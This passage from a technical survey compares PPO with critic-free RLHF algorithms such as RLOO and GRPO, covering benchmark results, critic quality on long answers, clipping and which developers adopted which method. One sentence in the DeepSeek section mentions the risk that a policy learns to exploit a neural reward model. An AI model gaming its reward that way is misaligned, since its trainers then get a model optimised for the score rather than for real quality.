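| Mean answer length, in characters | 1,729 | 1,843 | 2,200 |

GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers on all three benchmarks. RLOO's answers were 27% longer than the original model's and PPO's were 7% longer, which may have inflated RLOO's lead on Arena Hard. But RLOO also led by 14 points on AlpacaEval after correcting for length, and each of those scores has a standard error of less than 2 points.

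The paper suggests that the critic made PPO's training biased and unstable. The reward curves are consistent with this, since RLOO raised the reward much further, but the PPO run may also just have trained poorly. PPO improved the Arena Hard score by only 2.9 points, about the uncertainty in a single score, so on that benchmark the policy was hardly distinguishable from the model it started from. Because the team started the critic from the reward model and searched over several settings, this is better evidence that PPO is hard to get right than the 2024 comparison was, though it is weaker evidence about what PPO can achieve when it works.

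Sun, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Importance Sampling*, report the reward and the KL divergence from the reference model for PPO and GRPO. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 Instruct model on the helpfulness part of the HH data, using a learned reward model and three random seeds per method.

| Method | Reward | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.211 ± 0.046 | 0.434 ± 0.054 |
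| GRPO | 0.236 ± 0.023 | 0.778 ± 0.153 |
| RGPO, the paper's own method | 0.243 ± 0.056 | 0.364 ± 0.019 |

GRPO's reward was 0.025 higher than PPO's, which is less than the variation between PPO's seeds. GRPO's KL divergence was 1.8 times PPO's. The paper gives 2.1 times in one place, but that is the ratio between GRPO and RGPO.

PPO had a KL penalty to limit drift in these runs and GRPO did not, so GRPO's larger divergence, which kept rising throughout training, is not evidence against removing the critic. A fair test of the critic would give both methods the same penalty. The runs were also short, at 400 steps with a batch size of 4, and the only measure of answer quality was the reward model's score. The results show that a small gain in reward can come with a lot of extra drift, but people's preferences between the two policies remain untested.

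### When updates need a limit

Evidence from mathematics suggests that some settings need clipping or a similar limit on how far the policy can move. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,460 problems it could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should eventually solve all of them. Methods that used the probability ratio without such a limit improved at first and then collapsed, while methods with a suitable limit reached nearly perfect scores. The collapse occurred even though learning rates were very low, as they were in the 2024 comparison.

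Part of the problem was a small mismatch in token probabilities between the generating software and the training software, which grew until the policy collapsed. The team traced most of the damage to at most 0.5% of the updates. In these, the answer was wrong and the update had lowered the probability of one of the answer's tokens by more than 0.5, for example from 0.9 to 0.3. Blocking only these updates kept training stable.

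This supports having a limit, but not necessarily the one PPO uses. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81 and PPO's usual clipping has no effect, although the policy has changed a lot. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and PPO blocks any further increase, although the policy has barely changed. Qi and colleagues therefore limit the change in probability instead of the ratio.

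A program checked the answers to these problems, so the results are only indirect evidence about training with human preferences. In two experiments with a learned reward model, the team's limit raised the reward faster and further than GRPO's clipping, but those experiments included neither a method without any limit nor PPO with a critic. Ahmadian and colleagues' finding can still hold for short answers and two updates per batch, while longer training on long answers needs more protection.

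### Critics on long answers

The case for a critic is also stronger when answers are long. A simple model gives a rough estimate of how much a perfect critic could help. Suppose the rewards of answers to one prompt have a variance of 1, and each token reveals an equal share of what will make the answer good or bad. A perfect critic accounts for everything the earlier tokens have revealed, so at $\lambda = 1$ the only variance left in the advantage comes from the rest of the answer. This averages 0.5 over all the tokens. RLOO with four answers leaves a variance of 1.33 at every token, because its baseline doesn't depend on the text so far. The perfect critic would therefore reduce the noise by roughly as much as generating 2.7 times as many answers.

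In this model the ratio is the same for any answer length, but generating 2.7 times as many answers adds much more compute when each has 5,000 tokens instead of 50. A real critic will provide only part of this benefit, and how much depends on how well it can judge an unfinished answer.

In 2024, Kazemnejad and colleagues found that ordinary PPO critics predicted poorly on mathematics problems and were barely better than chance at choosing between alternative next steps. Their method, VinePPO, replaces the critic's predictions with the average result of several continuations sampled from the same point. Sampling gave more accurate values and produced better policies than PPO.

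VAPO, the 2025 recipe for reasoning models, produced a result more favourable to PPO. With a critic trained in advance, it beat DAPO, which has no critic, by about ten points on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. VAPO also made several other changes to the training, so the critic can't be credited with the whole gap, but the result shows that PPO can work on long reasoning, where it had failed earlier.

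The two findings are compatible if critics can be good but usually get too little training. In their 2026 work on frozen critics, Li and colleagues tracked a critic through a long PPO run on mathematics. Its explained variance rose from about −32, far worse than having no critic, to about 0.55 after 800 steps. They also tested how often the critic valued a correct solution above an incorrect one to the same problem. An early version did so 76.5% of the time, and a late version 84.2%. Always choosing the shorter solution would have been right 58.3% of the time.

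However, those figures are for solutions that had reached their end or the length limit, and a baseline has to work at every token. After 1,024 tokens, the same critic still ranked good and bad attempts at the same problem correctly only about 60% of the time. So for much of the answer, even a well-trained critic provided little of the benefit in the simple model above.

Li and colleagues did not train a comparable policy without a critic on the same checked answers. Their experiments therefore show that a critic can learn to predict well, but not that it leads to a better policy. They describe other 2026 attempts to improve the critic, including critics that generate text and a method that relies on the critic only to the extent that it explains the rewards.

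All of these results on long answers come from problems where a program can check the solution, so they are only indirect evidence about RLHF. In mathematics, a single wrong step can decide whether the reward is 1 or 0, and a critic that detects that step can direct the update to the right tokens. A reward model's score for a chat answer often depends on many smaller qualities spread through the text, such as tone, detail and relevance, so finding the decisive token may matter less, even when the answer is long.

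## Which algorithm developers have used, and why PPO became the default

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all trained assistants with PPO before Ahmadian and colleagues published their comparison in 2024. Since then, most developers who disclose their methods have switched to algorithms without a critic. PPO dominated RLHF until about 2023 but no longer does, although it is still commonly described as dominant.

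### PPO up to 2023

Ouyang and colleagues used PPO to train InstructGPT. Reinforcement learning lowered the policy's scores on public language benchmarks, so they added the log-probability of ordinary pretraining text, multiplied by a constant, to the objective. Each update then raised the reward while keeping the policy good at predicting text. Labellers liked the answers about equally with and without this term.

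Anthropic also used PPO for its 2022 assistant, updating the reward model and the policy about once a week with fresh human comparisons (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The researchers found that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, so doubling the gain in reward took about four times the divergence.

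Meta used PPO for Llama 2 in 2023, but only late in the process. In the earlier rounds of RLHF, the 70-billion-parameter model generated several answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and Meta fine-tuned on those. Meta trained the smaller models on the large model's selected answers. It later added PPO to this procedure and ran it for 200 to 400 batches of 512 answers. At about 330 seconds per batch, PPO on the largest model took between 18 and 37 hours.

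Many open projects followed OpenAI in using PPO. Lambert recalls that people widely understood ChatGPT to use a variant of PPO, and that many early efforts built on it. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) names PPO itself as the last of three stages in training an assistant, after SFT and reward modelling.

### Why developers chose PPO

PPO was OpenAI's default reinforcement learning algorithm two years before the company's researchers applied it to text. OpenAI's 2017 announcement said it chose PPO for its ease of use and good performance. With policy gradient methods, small updates make progress very slow, and large ones can ruin the policy. PPO reduced this risk and was much simpler than the two main alternatives in the announcement. TRPO was awkward to use when the policy and critic shared a network, and ACER needed a store of old samples and extra corrections.

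PPO's reputation for simplicity comes from those comparisons. It is more complicated than REINFORCE, which needs neither a critic nor a probability ratio.

Later teams mostly took PPO from earlier work. Alec Radford, one of PPO's five authors, also worked on the papers by Ziegler and colleagues and by Stiennon and colleagues. Ouyang and colleagues then said they were following Stiennon and colleagues in using PPO, and Meta said the same for Llama 2. Neither team reported testing REINFORCE. Reusing a method that had worked and had public code was a sensible way to avoid an expensive failed run, but it isn't evidence that PPO was the better algorithm.

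PPO has advantages over plain REINFORCE because its clipped update allows several passes over the same answers and tolerates answers generated by a slightly older version of the policy. Meta relied on this tolerance when it split each batch of 512 answers into eight groups of 64 and made one update on each group. By the last group, the policy had already changed seven times since it generated the answers.

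Neither advantage depends on the critic, since GRPO has both without one. They are good reasons to use PPO's update rule, but they don't explain why developers kept training a critic alongside the policy.

Earlier work on text generation gave a better reason to use a critic. In 2015, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues at Facebook argued that REINFORCE was unlikely to succeed if it started from a random policy choosing among thousands of words. They first trained their networks on human-written text and then introduced reinforcement learning gradually. A critic reduces noise, which helps most when the starting policy is that weak. This reason for using one became much weaker as pretrained models improved, but developers kept using PPO for several more years. Habit probably explains much of why they kept the critic in RLHF, whereas the case for clipping rests largely on its merits.

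### The move away from PPO

Google was among the first large developers to choose an algorithm other than PPO. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, reported in February 2024 that the company had trained its first Gemma models using REINFORCE with a KL penalty. Google disclosed less about Gemma 1.1 that spring. *Gemma* (2024), the technical report, describes a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to human preferences, but says only that the policy was trained with a "novel reinforcement learning algorithm".

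Meta switched to DPO for Llama 3 later that year. It had tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially at following precise instructions. Meta still fitted a reward model to comparisons and used it to select sampled answers for supervised training.

Nvidia chose RLOO for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, which did much better than the PPO version in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 with DPO, then with GRPO using a learned reward model. By the end of 2024, four large developers had each published a different alternative to PPO, and all four still used human comparisons.

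DeepSeek did most to make GRPO popular. It introduced the algorithm for mathematics and then used it for DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. An experimental version of R1, R1-Zero, was rewarded by rules that checked whether the answer was correct and in the required format, instead of by a learned reward model. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's explanation that the policy might learn to exploit a neural reward model in large-scale training.

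DeepSeek still used learned rewards in 2025, though R1-Zero is sometimes taken to show otherwise. The finished R1 used reward models for general requests, where a program can't check whether an answer is good. Changing the algorithm and changing the reward are separate decisions, since GRPO works with both learned rewards and programmatic checks.

The change of algorithm is now well established for reasoning models, where Li and colleagues describe the usual recipe in 2026 as PPO with its critic replaced by a baseline from several answers to the same prompt. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) still calls PPO the principal reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF and credits its simplicity and reliability, though it acknowledges that the critic is resource-intensive and slows training. PPO was the principal algorithm for InstructGPT and its early successors, but the reports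 published since 2024 don't support the claim that it still is.

### Where the rewards come from now

Developers have also found other ways to reward answers that a program can't check. Mistral trained the reasoning versions of its small Ministral 3 models with GRPO in two stages. According to *Ministral 3* (2026), the first stage covered mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The second added general chat and open-ended questions, with a rubric for each prompt. A language model judged each answer against the rubric, and the reward was the fraction of criteria it met.

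If an answer meets four of five criteria, its reward is 0.8. This is easier to interpret than a Bradley-Terry score, and it has a fixed zero. But a rubric with five criteria allows only six different rewards, so ties are common, and GRPO learns nothing from a group of tied answers even if people would clearly prefer one of them.

DeepSeek went further and dropped conventional reward models, which output a single number (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). For tasks that are hard to check, it uses a generative reward model, which follows rubrics and reasons in text before giving a score. The policy also serves as this reward model, and reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its judging. DeepSeek says this needs only a small set of human annotations. The obvious risk is that a policy that can't recognise a certain kind of mistake will neither avoid nor penalise it.

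GRPO is no longer the last step of DeepSeek's training either. The company trains separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding with GRPO, and then combines more than ten of them into one model by on-policy distillation. The final model, or student, generates its own answers and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities on them. The objective is to minimise

$$\sum_i w_i\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_i)$$

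where $\pi$ is the student, $\pi_i$ is a specialist and $w_i$ is that specialist's weight.

A simple way to train the student to match the specialist is a policy gradient in which each sampled token has an advantage of $\log(\pi_i/\pi)$, where $\pi_i$ is the specialist's probability for the token and $\pi$ is the student's. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.2, the advantage is $\log 2.5 \approx 0.92$ when the specialist gives it 0.5, and about −1.39 when the specialist gives it 0.05. DeepSeek found this estimate too noisy and often unstable, so it compares the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary instead. The method still samples online, but this stage has no reward model or critic.

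Developers still use reward models fitted to comparisons. Nvidia trained new ones for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), starting from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model. It kept the weighted Bradley-Terry loss from *HelpSteer2-Preference*, which had outperformed the ordinary and margin losses in its earlier tests. Later that year, Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* used a learned reward model for its RLHF stage. Alibaba's Qwen3 combined a reward model fitted to human preferences with rule-based rewards and model judges.

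Nvidia also trained generative reward models for *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Its first attempts, with the same Llama model, failed, but it succeeded after switching to a model already trained to reason before answering. Human preferences can therefore remain useful for training a generative reward model even without the Bradley-Terry loss.

| Model | Year | Algorithm | Source of the reward or preferences |
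|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 2022 | PPO | Reward model fitted to human rankings |
| Anthropic's assistant | 2022 | PPO | Reward model fitted to human comparisons |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | Fine-tuning on the best samples, then PPO | Separate reward models for helpfulness and safety |
| Gemma, first version | 2024 | REINFORCE | Reward model fitted to human comparisons |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | DPO | Human comparisons, with a reward model to select samples |
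| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 2024 | RLOO | Reward model fitted to human comparisons |
| Qwen2.5 | 2024 | DPO, then GRPO | Comparisons, then a learned reward model |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | GRPO | Rules for reasoning, reward models for general requests |
| Ministral 3, reasoning versions | 2026 | GRPO | Questions with known answers, then a model judge with rubrics |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | GRPO for specialists, then distillation | Rules and tests, and a generative reward model with rubrics |

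The table over-represents developers who publish their models' weights, because they also tend to publish their methods. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose which algorithm they use for their current flagship models. Any of them could still be using PPO, so nobody can work out its share of all training from public reports.

### What the open-source libraries support

TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models after pretraining, began more than six years ago and now has about 3 million downloads a month. *TRL v1.0* (2026) divides the library's methods into a stable group, where updates shouldn't break users' code without warning, and an experimental group with no such promise. The stable group includes SFT, DPO, reward modelling, RLOO and GRPO. PPO is still available, but the *TRL* documentation marks it as experimental.

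Hugging Face decides which methods to make stable by weighing how much people use them against the work of maintaining them, so its decision about PPO doesn't mean it found that PPO produces worse models. RLOO and GRPO share large parts of their code almost line for line, so supporting both takes little more work than supporting one. The trainer for reward models is stable, which suggests that many users still fit them to comparisons.

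Hugging Face also compared TRL with eight other libraries at the end of March 2026. The table leaves out Tinker, which provides only low-level building blocks.

| Library | Online methods | Time since last release |
|---|---|---|
| TRL | PPO, GRPO, RLOO and others | Released that day |
| OpenRLHF | PPO, REINFORCE++, GRPO, RLOO | 1 day |
| veRL | PPO, GRPO, RLOO, REINFORCE++, DAPO and others | 1 week |
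| PRIME-RL | GRPO-style, asynchronous | 7 weeks |
| OAT | PPO, GRPO, online DPO | 3 months |
| LLaMA-Factory | PPO, through TRL | 3 months |
| torchtune | PPO, with GRPO in development | 11 months |
| PipelineRL | GRPO, asynchronous | No formal release |

Six of the eight libraries still support PPO. But the two that offered only PPO had gone months without a release, while PRIME-RL and PipelineRL specialise in asynchronous GRPO. Asynchronous training relies on being able to learn from answers generated by an older version of the model, an ability that once favoured PPO over REINFORCE.

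Newer teaching material shows a similar shift. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) covers GRPO, DAPO, RLOO and GSPO in separate chapters or sections but has no chapter on PPO. The book covers only rewards that a program can check and training on a few GPUs, so it is better evidence about small reasoning projects than about RLHF.

### Where developers still choose PPO

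Developers still use PPO for long tasks. Yang and colleagues, for example, used it to train a terminal agent in 2026. They trained the critic in advance, and they set $\lambda$ to 1 so that errors in the critic's predictions would not bias the updates.

Their main run also gave rewards during the task instead of only at the end, so Ahmadian and colleagues' point that a critic has no intermediate rewards to predict doesn't apply. Sampling many attempts at each task also takes a lot of compute when each attempt is a long series of commands, which makes a group baseline less attractive.

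Researchers are still trying to fix PPO's critic. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) lists several recent PPO variants for reasoning and agents, and identifies a weakness it calls value flattening, in which critics' value estimates distinguish between responses but fail to follow changes in value within a response. This weakens the main argument for using a critic, which is that it can give different tokens different credit. The running-sum critic in *TPPO* is another attempt to fix the same problem.

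*Start Classifying* (2026) replaces the ordinary critic, which outputs one number, with a categorical critic, which assigns probabilities to a range of possible values. A categorical critic can distinguish an answer that will certainly earn 0.5 from one that is equally likely to earn 0 or 1, though both average 0.5. This makes the training target richer than the average alone.

*Start Classifying* also lists refinements that recent reasoning systems have added to PPO, including separate upper and lower clipping limits, training the critic in advance, and sampling a group of answers to each prompt. PPO and its alternatives have therefore become more alike. GRPO's clipping comes from PPO, and many PPO systems now sample in groups as GRPO does. The remaining difference between PPO and its alternatives is the critic, and the developers who keep the critic mostly train models on tasks with checkable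 results, not on human comparisons.
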